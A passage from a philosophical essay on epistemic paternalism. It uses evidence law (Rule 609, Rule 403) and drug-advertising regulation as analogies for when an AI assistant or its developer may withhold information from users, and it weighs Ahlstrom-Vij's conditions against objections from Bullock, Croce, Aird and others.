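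The court may still admit the conviction if the defendant testifies, because Rule 609 allows lawyers to use a witness's criminal record to attack their truthfulness. Miller (2014) explains that this is also an inference from character to conduct, but here the inference is that the witness tends to deceive people and is therefore probably lying now. *Rule 609. Impeachment by Evidence of a Criminal Conviction* sets different tests for different witnesses when the crime was punishable by more than a year in prison. The court admits most witnesses' convictions unless Rule 403 excludes them, but it admits a criminal defendant's conviction only if its probative value outweighs its prejudicial effect on him. Convictions for crimes of dishonesty, such as perjury, are admitted regardless of this balance.

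A burglary conviction seems weak evidence that someone lies under oath. *In My Opinion*, an opinion piece in Northeastern Law Magazine, attributes its use as such evidence to the "dubious logic" that anyone who breaks the law has lied to society. The judge can instruct jurors to consider the conviction only when deciding whether to believe the defendant, not whether he is the sort of person who commits burglary. Jurors then have to draw an inference that the conviction barely supports while ignoring the more obvious one.

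Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, writes that many courts have misapplied the test for defendants by admitting convictions that were inflammatory or similar to the crime charged. Similar convictions most encourage jurors to conclude that the defendant has done it again. Higher courts seldom correct the mistake, because a defendant can appeal such a ruling only if he testified, and the ruling may have persuaded him not to testify.

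The advisory committee therefore proposed to admit these convictions only if their value *substantially* outweighs the prejudice. It had rejected more drastic proposals, including abolishing Rule 609, and it approved this one by seven votes to two in May 2026, with the Justice Department in favour. The Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure (2026), which reviews the advisory committees' proposals, unanimously recommended it to the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policy-making body. But on October 20, Bantz (2026) reported in *New Rule On Invoking Defendant's Past Convictions Hits Snag* that the Conference's senior executive arm had intervened and the Justice Department had withdrawn its support.

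The proposal was partly meant to stop the rule from deterring defendants from testifying. Testifying is a right worth protecting for its own sake, and it also affects accuracy. A defendant who stays silent to hide his record deprives the jurors of his account of what happened, so a rule that admits more convictions can leave them with less evidence overall. This is one reason admitting a conviction is not free in Good's sense.

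### Exclusions that do not aim at accuracy

Many exclusions would make sense even if jurors were ideal reasoners. Jackson notes that Goldman acknowledged that courts have many other reasons to withhold relevant evidence. We can apply the interpretation test for AI refusals here too, by asking whether the court would still exclude the evidence if the jurors were certain to interpret it correctly.

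Drugs that the police find in an illegal search may be excellent evidence of guilt, and jurors are unlikely to misunderstand them. Courts exclude such evidence mainly to discourage illegal searches, a reason that would apply even if every juror weighed evidence perfectly. Similarly, the privilege for conversations between lawyers and clients lets people speak frankly to their lawyers, although it keeps some confessions from the jury.

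Other rules have mixed purposes. If a shop repairs its stairs after a customer falls, Rule 407 prevents the customer from using the repair to prove that the shop was negligent. The rule keeps jurors from wrongly treating the repair as an admission of fault, and it also avoids discouraging repairs. Joshi, whose test for representative summaries appeared earlier, thinks even the rules on past crimes may be partly about incentives. If a criminal record made convictions much easier to get, for instance, the police would have more reason to charge past offenders on weak evidence.

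These other purposes weaken the courtroom as a precedent for epistemic paternalism, because only some rules of evidence withhold facts for the sake of accuracy. Courts exclude illegally seized drugs to deter police from illegal searches, for example, so that rule doesn't help an AI developer justify hiding a statistic.

### Objections to excluding evidence for accuracy

Critics of exclusion can ask why courts don't trust jurors with past convictions when they trust them with eyewitnesses, confessions and disagreements between experts, which are also easy to misjudge. In most of these cases courts rely on argument, so the defence lawyer cross-examines the eyewitness and a second expert explains what the first got wrong. A lawyer could likewise tell jurors that 30% of innocent defendants have a past conviction. If they understood and used that figure, they would arrive at 33% rather than 71%,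 a better result than withholding the conviction could achieve.

This objection is strong when jurors exaggerate because they are missing a fact that somebody can supply. It is weaker when nobody has a reliable figure, or when jurors understand the figure and convict anyway because they dislike the defendant. Explaining the figure also takes court time, and a long dispute about the defendant's past could distract the jury from what happened on the night of the burglary. Rule 403 allows judges to consider both the delay and the distraction.

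The federal rules also apply to trials without a jury, but a judge who is asked to exclude a conviction usually has to learn about it in order to rule. The ruling then comes too late to protect a judge who can't set the conviction aside, and there was little danger that a judge who can would misuse it. Exclusion still limits how the judge can justify the verdict, because the judge can't cite the conviction and must find enough support in the remaining evidence.

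The history of Rule 609 suggests a further objection, that whoever decides what to exclude may decide badly. To apply the balancing test well, a judge has to estimate both what a conviction proves and what jurors will take it to prove. According to Furman's committee, many judges got the balance wrong even though they had legal training, the details of the case and arguments from both sides. Their record shows that a sound general argument for withholding can be misapplied, though not that exclusion harms accuracy, since they erred by admitting too much. A developer writing a single rule for millions of conversations has less information than a judge.

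### Why trials are a special case

Joshi doubts that epistemic paternalism is usually justified, but thinks judges may be an exception. In a criminal trial, the most important question by far is whether the prosecution has proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The jurors don't choose this question, and the judge knows it before deciding which evidence would help them answer it.

An assistant usually has to guess what question a user is trying to answer. Someone who asks for the number of reported deaths after a vaccination may be deciding whether to get the vaccine, checking a relative's claim, or writing an article about how health authorities look for side effects. Withholding the number might help the first user reach a true belief about safety, but it would leave the second unable to check the claim and the third without a basic fact.

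The second and third users illustrate what Joshi calls epistemic spillover, in which withholding evidence about one question unintentionally affects a person's beliefs about another. This also happens in court, where jurors who never hear about a burglary conviction may think better of the defendant's character than they should. Joshi considers this insignificant compared with reaching the right verdict. That seems right, since the jurors are there to decide one charge and may never meet the defendant again. An assistant has no comparable reason to discount its users' other questions, which may matter more to them than the one the developer had in mind.

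Joshi also points out that the restriction on jurors ends with the trial, after which they can presumably look into whatever they like. Jurors know when the trial ends, and they know from the start that they are hearing only what the judge allows. By contrast, a rule that an assistant should omit the vaccine count applies to every conversation until the developer changes it, and users may have no cue that anything is missing. Joshi similarly points out that governments that want the public to hold an accurate view on some issue would have to keep interfering for as long as the issue mattered.

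Courts also differ from AI assistants in a way that doesn't depend on Joshi's argument. Jurors decide what happens to someone else, and the defendant has a strong claim to an accurate decision. This can justify limiting what jurors hear even if they would prefer to know everything. When someone asks an assistant about a vaccine for themselves, a mistaken judgment would mostly harm the person whose inquiry the assistant is restricting. The case for interference is stronger when the user is deciding for a child or a patient, although the motive is then partly to prevent harm to others. Courts have a public authority that a private developer lacks, too.

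Some assistants have jobs that are much more like a trial. Suppose a university has one remove students' names from exam scripts before marking, without asking the markers, because the names might bias their judgment. The markers only have to decide how good each script is. The names would tell them little that helps with this, and the university can restore them once the marks are final. If an assistant removed the same names from a general search of the university's records, it would be withholding them from people with many other reasons to want them.

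## Regulating drug advertising: restricting claims from interested speakers

Drug-advertising law restricts what a company with something to sell can tell the general public, whereas a judge withholds facts from a jury that has one question to decide. A prosecutor also wants to win, but the defence lawyer can answer whatever the prosecutor says. Viewers of a drug commercial don't hear a reply that tells them what the company left out.

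Goldman counted the regulation of advertising as epistemic paternalism, alongside the rules of evidence and the school curriculum. The idea is that consumers will have more accurate beliefs if false and misleading claims never reach them. Advertising regulation is a less clear example than the jury, because the law restricts sellers to improve consumers' beliefs. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued in *Paternalism* that truth-in-advertising laws and food and drug laws should not count as paternalistic, since they give people information. That seems right about a rule that makes companies list side effects, but it is less convincing when a rule stops a company from saying something true that consumers would like to know, because the rule then limits the consumers' inquiry too.

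### Why it matters who is speaking

A true statement can be weaker evidence when it comes from a seller. Suppose a new drug has a 20% chance of working. A trial gives a favourable result 80% of the time if the drug works and 10% of the time if it doesn't. If a researcher with nothing to sell runs one trial and reports a favourable result, the odds that the drug works should rise eightfold, taking the probability from 20% to 67%.

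Now suppose the manufacturer runs ten trials and advertises one favourable result. Even a useless drug would produce at least one favourable result in ten trials 65% of the time, so the advertisement should raise the odds that the drug works only about one and a half times, to a probability of 28%. The manufacturer may have used exactly the same words as the researcher. A viewer who knew about the other nine trials could allow for them, but the company has no reason to mention them. The problem is real, and *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) cites a series of studies showing that favourable drug trials are more likely to be published.

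Restricting sellers' claims can also give the public more information overall, by making the remaining claims more informative. Suppose half of all heartburn drugs are better than their main rival, but every manufacturer says that its own drug is. Hearing the claim should then leave your estimate at 50%. If a regulator blocks nine out of ten false claims and none of the true ones, a claim that gets through is 91% likely to be true. Excluding a burglary conviction from a trial has no comparable effect on the rest of the evidence.

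### The American rules

Drug companies write the labels for their products, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews and approves them. Advertisements must be consistent with the approved label and present a "fair balance" between benefits and risks. Federal law also requires each prescription drug advertisement to include a brief summary of the drug's side effects, its effectiveness and when patients should not take it.

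These rules leave room for misleading claims. Schwartz and Woloshin note that the FDA takes "effectiveness" to mean the condition the drug treats, so an advertisement can comply without saying how well the drug works. Their earlier study of popular magazines found that only 13% of drug advertisements gave any data on benefits. One advertisement that gave a figure claimed that the cholesterol drug Lipitor "cuts the risk of stroke by nearly half". The risk over four years had fallen from 2.8% to 1.5%, so the claim was true, but the drug prevented only about 13 strokes for every 1,000 people who took it.

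Printed advertisements must contain the full summary of risks. Mondaq's *FDA Proposes To Eliminate "Adequate Provision" For Broadcast Prescription Drug Advertising* explains that television and radio advertisements can instead state only the most important risks if they make "adequate provision" for people to find the rest, for example by giving a website and a telephone number. This option dates from 1969, but companies rarely used it until the FDA clarified in 1997 what would count as adequate. By 2024 they were spending over $10 billion a year advertising prescription drugs to consumers, according to *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (Wang, Davis and colleagues, 2026).

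The law is stricter about "off-label" uses, which the FDA has not approved. Doctors may prescribe a drug for such a use, but its manufacturer generally may not promote it for that use. The FDA treats promotion as evidence of what the company intends the drug for, so advertising a blood-pressure drug as a cure for baldness can make selling it illegal. This restriction can keep true information from patients and doctors. It also gives companies a reason to test a new use properly before they profit from it, and that purpose would remain even if everyone interpreted advertisements correctly. The restriction is therefore only partly an example of epistemic paternalism, as are many rules of evidence.

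In September 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would end the adequate-provision option, enforce the existing rules more strictly and watch social media more closely, according to Covington's *FDA and HHS Announce New Measures to Curb Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertising* (2025). The health department, HHS, called the option a loophole that had confused patients and led them to demand drugs they did not need. The crackdown included about 100 cease-and-desist letters. JD Supra's *FDA pushes for broader powers to curb misleading direct-to-consumer drug advertising* reports that in March 2026 the FDA warned 30 telehealth companies about illegal marketing of weight-loss drugs.

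The FDA plans to publish its proposal to end adequate provision in December 2026. Without it, broadcast advertisements would have to include the full summary of risks, which for most drugs would take several minutes to read out. In *Coming Soon*, the lawyers Levy and Wasserstein (2026) think this could amount to a ban, because companies could not afford such long commercials. The FDA itself expects "a decrease or cessation of product advertising". Zywicki (2026) quotes this phrase against the agency in *FDA's Back-Door Drug Ad Ban Makes Paternalism Great Again*.

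Zywicki has a point about the form of the rule, which only requires companies to say more but may stop them from saying anything. Any remaining commercials might also inform viewers less, because someone who hears sixty side effects in a row will struggle to pick out the dangerous ones. Companies could avoid the requirement by running "unbranded" advertisements about a disease, which are exempt from fair balance, according to Mondaq's *What To Watch*. The advocacy group Public Citizen would prefer an open ban. According to Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Public Citizen Petitions the FDA To Ban Direct-to-Consumer Advertising of Prescription Drugs*, the group argued in its July 2026 petition that neither new regulations nor stricter enforcement can adequately address the harms.

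The European Union bans the advertising of prescription drugs to the public. Wang and colleagues name the United States and New Zealand as the only countries that explicitly allow it. But banning the seller's claims does not ensure that anyone else will supply better ones. *Communication of anticancer drug benefits and related uncertainties to patients and clinicians* shows that European guidance permits package leaflets to describe a medicine's benefits if they avoid promotion, yet Wang and colleagues report that these leaflets currently lack information on benefits and uncertainties. The ban spares European patients commercials claiming that a drug cuts the risk of stroke by nearly half, but they still won't learn from the leaflet that the risk falls from 2.8% to 1.5%.

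### Suppression or disclosure in three court cases

American courts have generally preferred disclosure to suppression when a commercial claim is true or a disclaimer could make it accurate. In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down a Virginia law that barred pharmacists from advertising prescription drug prices. Virginia argued that price competition would drive careful pharmacists out of business and worsen service. The Court replied that the law protected customers only by keeping accurate information about lawful prices from them. It called this approach highly paternalistic and said the alternative was to assume that people will see their own interests if they are well enough informed. The state could still act against false or misleading advertising.

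Justice Rehnquist, dissenting, predicted that the ruling would let drug companies urge the public to ask their doctors for particular medicines, as they now do. A price is much easier to interpret than a claim about effectiveness, so the Court's confidence in informed customers is more plausible for the price advertising it ruled on than for the advertising Rehnquist worried about.

*Pearson v. Shalala* (1999) dealt with claims that are harder to interpret. Sellers of dietary supplements wanted to say, for example, that antioxidant vitamins may reduce the risk of some cancers. The FDA refused because scientists did not sufficiently agree, and it argued that such claims were bound to mislead. A federal appeals court found this argument almost frivolous because it assumed that shoppers could not exercise any judgment when buying. The court took more seriously the FDA's argument that shoppers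 could not easily check the claims themselves, but thought a disclaimer might solve that problem. It therefore required the agency to consider options such as a disclaimer that the evidence was inconclusive. The court left open a ban on claims that the evidence mostly contradicted, or on claims for which the agency could show that disclaimers would confuse people.

In *Thompson v. Western States Medical Center* (2002), the Supreme Court considered compounded drugs, which pharmacists mix for individual patients. Congress had exempted these drugs from FDA approval on condition that pharmacists did not advertise particular ones. The Court struck down the advertising restriction by five votes to four, mainly because the government could have limited large-scale compounding without restricting speech. The dissenters worried that advertisements would lead patients to press doctors for drugs they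 did not need. The majority answered that the government may not suppress truthful commercial information to stop people from making bad decisions with it. The majority added that if patients might wrongly assume the FDA had tested a compounded drug, the government could require a warning label.

These decisions apply constitutional limits on government, so they do not determine what a private developer may filter. Whether the law protects an AI system's output as speech is a separate question. The reasoning is still useful for judging assistants. Under it, whoever wants to suppress a claim must show that adding information would not work, which experiments can help to settle.

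### Experiments with facts boxes and disclaimers

Schwartz, Woloshin and their colleague Gilbert Welch developed a "drug facts box" to supply what advertisements leave out. It is a one-page table comparing outcomes for people who took a drug in a trial with outcomes for people who did not. In one of two national trials published in 2009, the researchers showed 231 people advertisements for two heartburn drugs, using real data and invented names. Some participants also saw facts boxes, and the others saw the standard brief summaries. When asked to choose a drug, 68% of those with facts boxes picked the better one, compared with 31% of the others.

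The differences in understanding were larger still. Wiencke reports in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"* that 70% of the facts-box group recognised that the better heartburn drug was "a lot more effective", compared with 8% of the control group. In the second trial, which used two drugs for preventing heart disease, 72% of participants with the boxes correctly identified how much one of the drugs reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9% of those without them. In the control group, 65% overestimated the benefit by a factor of ten or more.

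The facts boxes changed both the information and its layout, so these trials can't show which made the difference. *Risk communication in tables versus text* (Brick, McDowell and Freeman, 2020) kept the information the same, giving 2,305 UK residents either a table or a written passage about antibiotics for ear infections or flu vaccines. The table improved comprehension by 0.39 standard deviations, which put the average table reader ahead of about 65% of passage readers. After six weeks the advantage in recall was only 0.12 standard deviations, and the two groups did not differ in their treatment decisions. This suggests that people in the 2009 trials benefited mostly from getting the numbers at all. The study is also useful because it is independent of Schwartz and Woloshin, who cofounded a company, Informulary, and own shares in it.

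Explaining how to interpret the data can also help. In a later trial with 2,944 participants, Schwartz and Woloshin added short explanations to some of the facts boxes. Among participants told that a drug that improves a laboratory measurement may not improve health, 71% chose a drug that reduced heart attacks over one that had only reduced cholesterol, compared with 59% of those not told. Explaining that the safety of new drugs is uncertain raised the share who chose an older, equally effective drug from 34% to 53%.

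Many people still chose badly after reading the explanations. A defender of filtering could say that they needed more protection, but the researchers did not test whether hiding the weaker drugs would work better than explaining them. In the 2009 trials, everyone saw the advertisements, so the results show that adding a facts box works better than adding the standard summary, but not whether people would have chosen even better with the facts box alone.

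Disclaimers that grade the evidence have done worse. After *Pearson*, the FDA began to allow "qualified health claims" on food, worded to show how strong the evidence is. FDA's *Experimental Study of Qualified Health Claims* compared three schemes for wording claims about olive oil, omega-3 fatty acids and green tea. In the existing scheme, only weaker claims had disclaimers about the evidence. The second described the evidence for every claim in words, and the third used school-style letter grades, with an A for the best-supported claims. The FDA judged the schemes partly by whether shoppers could tell the levels of evidence apart.

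Many shoppers could not. Packaging World's *FTC criticizes health claims* reports that FDA surveys and other research found that many consumers failed to identify the highest level of scientific certainty. In a study by the International Food Information Council, an industry-backed group, only 22% put the disclaimers in the right order. Someone arranging three disclaimers at random would succeed 17% of the time. The existing scheme has an obvious weakness, since shoppers have to know that a claim with no description has the strongest support. (Experiments with warning labels on news stories have examined a similar problem.)

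Shoppers can also mistake a disclaimer for an evaluation of the whole product, as consumers did in research cited by Berhaupt-Glickstein and Hallman (2017) in *Communicating scientific evidence in qualified health claims*. A shopper who sees a D grade next to a claim that green tea prevents cancer may conclude that the tea is of poor quality. The wording is also inconsistent, as the researchers found 36 formats for presenting the evidence among 53 claims.

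The two sets of experiments measured different things, but together they suggest that disclosure works best when it bears directly on the decision people are making. A facts box shows someone with heartburn how many people got better on each drug, while a graded disclaimer ranks a claim on a scale unfamiliar to the shopper. An assistant could explain the scale and check whether the user had understood it, so the failure of brief disclaimers on packets is only weak evidence that an assistant's explanation would fail.

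Even a clear explanation helps only if people believe it. In "A Model of Paternalism", on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson considers why regulators ban drugs instead of selling them with a label that says "would have banned". He argues that a regulator loses almost nothing by attaching a label, so consumers who suspect it of exaggerating won't fully believe the label. A regulator that can't persuade people may ban the drug instead.

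### When an assistant screens out sellers' claims

Suppose a user asks an assistant which of two heartburn drugs works better. The assistant's search returns a page on which one manufacturer promises the fastest relief available, and the FDA's review of the trial data. FDA reviews are public but typically run to hundreds of pages. The assistant could put the relevant results in a short table, much like a facts box, and could reasonably leave out the manufacturer's slogan.

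This differs from withholding the vaccine count, which health authorities publish whether it is high or low. The manufacturer chose its slogan because it sells the drug. The user had also asked for the count, but here they asked which drug works better, and the slogan barely helps to answer that. A misleading impression may also be harder to correct with the slogan. The assistant can compare the count with the expected number of deaths, but to put an advertised trial in context, it may need to know about trials the company never published. Screening is easier to justify when the information needed to correct a claim is unavailable.

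The argument supports screening particular claims by a seller, not everything it publishes. A manufacturer's website may list the latest safety recall or the correct dose, and a user could come to harm if the assistant ignored it. Other speakers have interests too. A health authority may want more people to get vaccinated, and a campaign group may want to discredit a company. If the assistant excluded everyone with a stake in the answer, it would have few sources left, and the developer would be choosing whose interests counted.

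If the user asks "the advert says this one works fastest, is that true?", the assistant has to discuss the claim because the user is trying to evaluate it. Even when the user has not mentioned the advert, the assistant can say "The manufacturer promises faster relief, but I found no trial comparing the two drugs." That one sentence prepares the user for the next time they see the advert. A developer that prefers to remove the claim silently should have some evidence that the sentence would mislead people, much as the court in *Pearson* required of the FDA.

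The case for screening is weaker if the assistant carries advertising. Suppose a manufacturer pays the developer to promote its heartburn drug. The developer could please this customer by screening out a rival's claims while telling users that it is protecting them from marketing. The rival's claims might be misleading, so an auditor who checked only whether they deserved removal would miss the bias. The auditor would also have to check whether the assistant removes equally misleading claims from the company that pays.

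Labelling paid passages would help, but only if the payment had no effect on the rest of the answer. A television viewer can usually see where the programme stops and the commercial begins, but an assistant could mention the sponsor's drug first, or spend longer on a rival's side effects, in an unlabelled paragraph. A paid mention of a prescription drug would presumably count as an advertisement and need a fair account of the risks, but a regulator would struggle to enforce this when every user gets a different answer. The developer would have to show that advertisers can't influence which facts the assistant selects, and users can't check this from a single reply.

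## The alignment and burden-of-proof conditions

Rule 403 and the *Pearson* decision each limit what officials may suppress in one setting. Ahlstrom-Vij proposed two conditions that would apply in any setting, including a conversation with an AI assistant.

### Why people turn down help they need

Ahlstrom-Vij thinks people are prone to bias and that their overconfidence makes that bias hard to correct. Suppose an assistant offers users a short lesson on side-effect statistics before it gives them any. Many who would misread the vaccine count are sure they wouldn't, so they skip the lesson. For the same reason, they would say no if the assistant asked whether to leave the count out. Ahlstrom-Vij concludes that if people can't see that they need help, someone else has to help them without asking.

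The argument also limits how much an assistant can rely on what users say about themselves. "I know it does not show cause" is weak evidence of understanding, because an overconfident user would write it too. A user who asks how the count compares with the 1,900 deaths expected in an ordinary week gives much better evidence.

People's overconfidence shows only that interference might help. Ahlstrom-Vij (2013), in *Justifying Epistemic Paternalism*, accepts that a full defence must also give general conditions for identifying when interference is justified. Interferers are human and may also be biased and overconfident, so their certainty isn't enough to justify interfering.

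### The two conditions

The burden-of-proof condition, in the wording Croce quotes, requires interferers to have evidence that the interference is highly likely to benefit everyone it affects "compared to relevant alternatives". So a developer can't justify leaving out the vaccine count just by showing that users do better without it than with the bare number. The developer must also compare the omission with other options, such as giving the number with an explanation.

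The alignment condition requires that non-epistemic reasons, such as those of health, justice or freedom, either support the interference or have no bearing on it. In a passage Bullock quotes, Ahlstrom-Vij imagines a government that controls the media and schools so completely that it can remove all misleading information. This might make its citizens' beliefs much more accurate, but there are very strong non-epistemic reasons not to give a government that much power.

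Ahlstrom-Vij considers the two conditions jointly sufficient to justify interfering. If an interferer meets the burden-of-proof condition, there is a good epistemic reason to interfere. If it also meets the alignment condition, no other kind of reason counts against interfering, so the interferer has nothing to weigh. This is an advantage because it is often unclear how to compare, for example, a thousand avoided false beliefs with a loss of privacy. The alignment condition requires an interferer to know only whether each reason counts for or against interfering, not how strong it is.

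The drawback of the alignment condition is that a very weak reason against interfering counts as much as a strong one. Bullock gives the case of Daphne, who may have up to a one in four chance of having a child with Tay-Sachs disease, a fatal genetic disorder. She takes a genetic test, becomes pregnant, and then decides she doesn't want to know the result. Her doctor knows she is not a carrier, so her growing anxiety is needless. It seems right to tell her, but the doctor would then fail the alignment condition, because overriding her wishes is a reason against telling her.

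Ahlstrom-Vij concedes that an interference can fail the alignment condition and still be justified when the reasons for it are much stronger than the reasons against it, though he thinks such cases are unusual. So alignment isn't necessary for justification, but this doesn't affect his claim of sufficiency. A developer whose filter fails the condition may still be able to defend it by weighing the reasons for and against it. But Daphne's doctor would be giving her information, so her case offers little support to a developer that wants to take information away.

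### Self-interested developers

The alignment condition concerns reasons, not whether the interferer and the user have the same interests. A patients' charity may want the same things as its users and still have a strong reason not to hide a drug's side effects from someone deciding whether to take it. There may also be no good reason against removing fake cancer cures, even if a company removes them only to avoid embarrassment.

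Suppose that leaving out the vaccine count protects a developer from lawsuits and bad press. If we count the developer's own interests as reasons, they support the omission and so satisfy the alignment condition. But suppose a rival earns more when its assistant gives alarming figures, because users stay longer. The rival's revenue is then a reason against the same omission, which would fail the condition. The condition would therefore favor profitable omissions over ones that cost the developer money, which is backwards.

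On a better reading, the only relevant reasons are those that could help justify the omission to the people it affects. The developer's profit is then usually irrelevant, because it doesn't help justify hiding a fact from a user, and losing some revenue is no objection to protecting one. A loss big enough to close the service would be different, because users would suffer too. On this reading, a developer's self-interest doesn't breach the alignment condition by itself, but it can lead to a breach. For example, if the developer lies to users about why it leaves the count out, the lie is a reason against the policy.

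Self-interest makes the developer's judgment less trustworthy, which matters for the burden of proof. A developer that benefits from an omission may run several tests of users' understanding and publicise only the one in which users did worst. It may also give up too early on explaining the information to users. Outsiders should therefore give its evidence less weight than the same evidence from someone with no stake in the result, and ask for independent tests.

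Aird (2022), in *A puzzle of epistemic paternalism*, thinks this problem rules out large-scale filtering. He accepts that removing Covid misinformation from social media works. But only governments and large companies can do it at scale, and he argues that neither can reliably serve the public's epistemic interests. When those interests conflict with a company's duties to its shareholders, he expects the shareholders to win "every time".

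Aird's evidence includes a whistleblower's report that Facebook knew its algorithm was radicalising users and did not fix it. This suggests that companies leave harmful material up when it is profitable, but not that they choose badly what to remove. A filter that costs its developer money is easier to trust. Aird's argument is stronger when the developer benefits from the omission, as a developer would if it feared bad press about the vaccine count. Even then, independent evidence could show that a particular filter helps users, so the argument supports outside checks better than a complete ban.

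### One filter for hundreds of millions of people

The word "everyone" makes the burden-of-proof condition very hard for a popular product to meet. Suppose a filter has a 99% chance of benefiting each person, independently of the others. It then has an 89% chance of benefiting all twelve members of a jury, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of benefiting all of a thousand users. With hundreds of millions of users, the chance is practically zero.

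On a more generous reading, the filter must be highly likely to benefit each person considered separately. Differences between users still matter on this reading, though the number of users doesn't. A nurse may need the vaccine count to answer a patient's question, and a researcher may need it to compare reporting systems. Both would have read the figure correctly, so they gain nothing from losing it. The developer could reply that it can't tell which users are nurses, so as far as it knows, any anonymous user probably benefits. But this reply no longer works once a user says she is a nurse, and the developer knew when it wrote the rule that some users would be nurses.

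The developer would also struggle to find the right evidence. Croce explains that Ahlstrom-Vij has large-scale policies in mind and expects interferers to rely on statistics. But statistics usually describe groups. If an experiment found that leaving out a figure reduced misreadings from 30% to 10%, some participants might still have been better off with it. Croce would also allow non-statistical reasons for believing that a particular person will benefit. For example, a parent doesn't need a trial to justify hiding a joke history book from a child. An assistant might learn enough about one user in a long conversation to have such reasons, but a developer setting a general rule can't know them in advance for every user.

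The alternative, requiring only that the average user benefits, would let an assistant withhold information even when this makes most users worse off. Suppose 1,000 people ask for the vaccine count, and 300 of them would misread the bare number. If the assistant leaves it out, each of those 300 gains 3 points by avoiding the misreading, and each of the other 700 loses 1 point by not getting the figure. The net gain is 300 × 3 − 700 × 1 = 200 points, an average of 0.2 per user, although 70% of users are worse off.

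Even this weaker standard can rule out the omission if it still includes Ahlstrom-Vij's comparison with alternatives. The 700 lose nothing if the assistant gives the count with an explanation. If the explanation prevents just 67 of the 300 misreadings, it gains 201 points, which is better than the omission. With these invented numbers, leaving out the count is better only if the explanation fails for more than three-quarters of the people who need it. The calculation also ignores effects on users' other beliefs, which Joshi thinks make paternalism harder to justify.

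The average standard is most plausible when nobody can tell in advance who will lose. A seat belt occasionally traps someone in a burning car, but wearing one lowers each driver's risk, so even a driver who gets trapped had good reason to accept a seat belt law beforehand. The nurse has no such reason to accept the omission, because she already knows she will lose.

A defender could answer that she benefits from filters on other subjects, such as tax or car repairs, so every user is better off overall. That might be true of someone who asks about many unfamiliar subjects. But people who use an assistant at work ask mostly about their own field, where filters are most likely to hinder them.

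Castro, Pham and Rubel (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism Online*, use a different test, which allows a platform to make a change without asking its users if nobody affected could reasonably reject it. They apply it to two decisions by Facebook. In 2018 Facebook stopped apps from reading users' events because this access had exposed private information about other people. Some users could no longer add events to their calendars automatically, but this was a minor inconvenience and Facebook had a strong reason for the change. In 2012 Facebook ran an experiment on 689,003 unwitting users, and for a week it hid either positive or negative posts from some of them. The subjects could reasonably reject this because Facebook was using them without permission, for little reason beyond curiosity.

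If an assistant mentions that a raw count exists and offers to provide it, the nurse only has to ask again, which is much like losing an automatic calendar entry. She has a stronger complaint if the reply hides the figure completely, especially if an explanation would protect novices almost as well. This test is easier to defend than the "everyone benefits" standard because it lets a developer impose a small inconvenience on some users for a good reason. It is also easier to defend than the average standard, under which enough small gains to other people could justify a serious loss to the nurse.

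### Personal sovereignty and Bullock's dilemma

Bullock's main objection to the alignment condition is that there is always a reason not to interfere with competent adults for their own good, because they have personal sovereignty, a claim to decide whether others may interfere in matters that mainly affect them.

On autonomy, Ahlstrom-Vij argues that epistemic paternalism often makes it easier for people to form their beliefs in an informed way. Like many philosophers, he also sees little value in epistemic autonomy if that means relying on no one else for knowledge, since no one can check everything personally. But someone who happily relies on doctors and encyclopedias can still object when an assistant secretly decides which facts they may see. Bullock is right that this is a separate complaint.

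Her objection leaves the alignment condition with very little use. Interfering with a competent adult for their own good would always fail it, so the interferer would still have to weigh reasons. The condition might still apply to decisions that mainly affect other people. Croce (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism, Personal Sovereignty, and One's Own Good*, imagines a recruiter, Jerry, who is biased against women. His colleague Kate gives him CVs with the applicants' personal details removed. Even if Jerry has a right to conduct his own inquiry, it doesn't outweigh the applicants' right to a fair assessment. But this argument justifies Kate's action by its benefit to the applicants, so it doesn't help a developer that claims to act for the user's sake.

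Bullock would therefore replace the alignment condition with a weighing condition, under which an interferer needs good reason to expect an epistemic improvement and no strong reason to expect that the person will be worse off overall. The interferer must then be able to say what an epistemic improvement is worth, and Bullock thinks both available answers raise problems.

One answer is that true beliefs and understanding contribute to wellbeing. Bullock thinks this makes epistemic paternalism just a part of ordinary paternalism. If wellbeing is what matters, it would be arbitrary to allow interference only for the sake of people's beliefs. The paternalist must then also accept interference that makes people's beliefs worse when this is good for them. For example, some patients develop side effects because they were warned to expect them, and an inflated opinion of oneself may help prevent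 depression. A developer that omits the vaccine count to protect users' health would seem to have the same reason to lie about it.

The other answer is that true beliefs are valuable in themselves, whether or not they improve anyone's life. Bullock imagines someone playing you physics lectures while you sleep. You learn quantum mechanics, but it doesn't interest you and makes no difference to your wellbeing. You would have good reason to be annoyed, and your new knowledge doesn't seem valuable enough to justify the intrusion.

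The first half of the dilemma shows that epistemic paternalism needs no separate justification if its aim is wellbeing. A developer that appeals to users' health has to answer the usual objections to paternalism about health. But lying to users can still be wrong because it betrays their trust, and a paternalist can accept that reason without claiming that true beliefs are always good for people.

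The second half shows that knowledge with no effect on someone's life is a poor reason to override their wishes. Most filters have a stronger justification, since a false belief about a vaccine, for example, can affect someone's health. The example is therefore less damaging to a paternalist who requires an interference to improve both the person's beliefs and their wellbeing. Bullock replies that this requirement would rule out ordinary paternalism such as seat belt laws, which improve wellbeing but not beliefs. But the paternalist could apply it only to interference with inquiry, if there were a reason to treat inquiry differently. One possible reason is that people need accurate beliefs and understanding to run their own lives.

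### Losing some autonomy now to gain more later

Pritchard suggested something similar before Bullock's paper appeared. People who understand their situation and options are better able to make their own choices, so an interference that reduces their autonomy in the short term could increase it later. If so, respect for autonomy can be a reason for interfering as well as against it. Pritchard claims only that this could happen, and he expects defenders of paternalism to show that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

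His reply works well for the algebra tutor that holds back an answer, since the student loses some control over one exercise but may learn to solve the next one without help. The reply works badly for the vaccine count, because a user who never sees the number doesn't learn to interpret it. Pritchard himself describes a conflict of this kind, in which hiding a fact keeps someone from doubting several truths but may also deny them a crucial step towards understanding.

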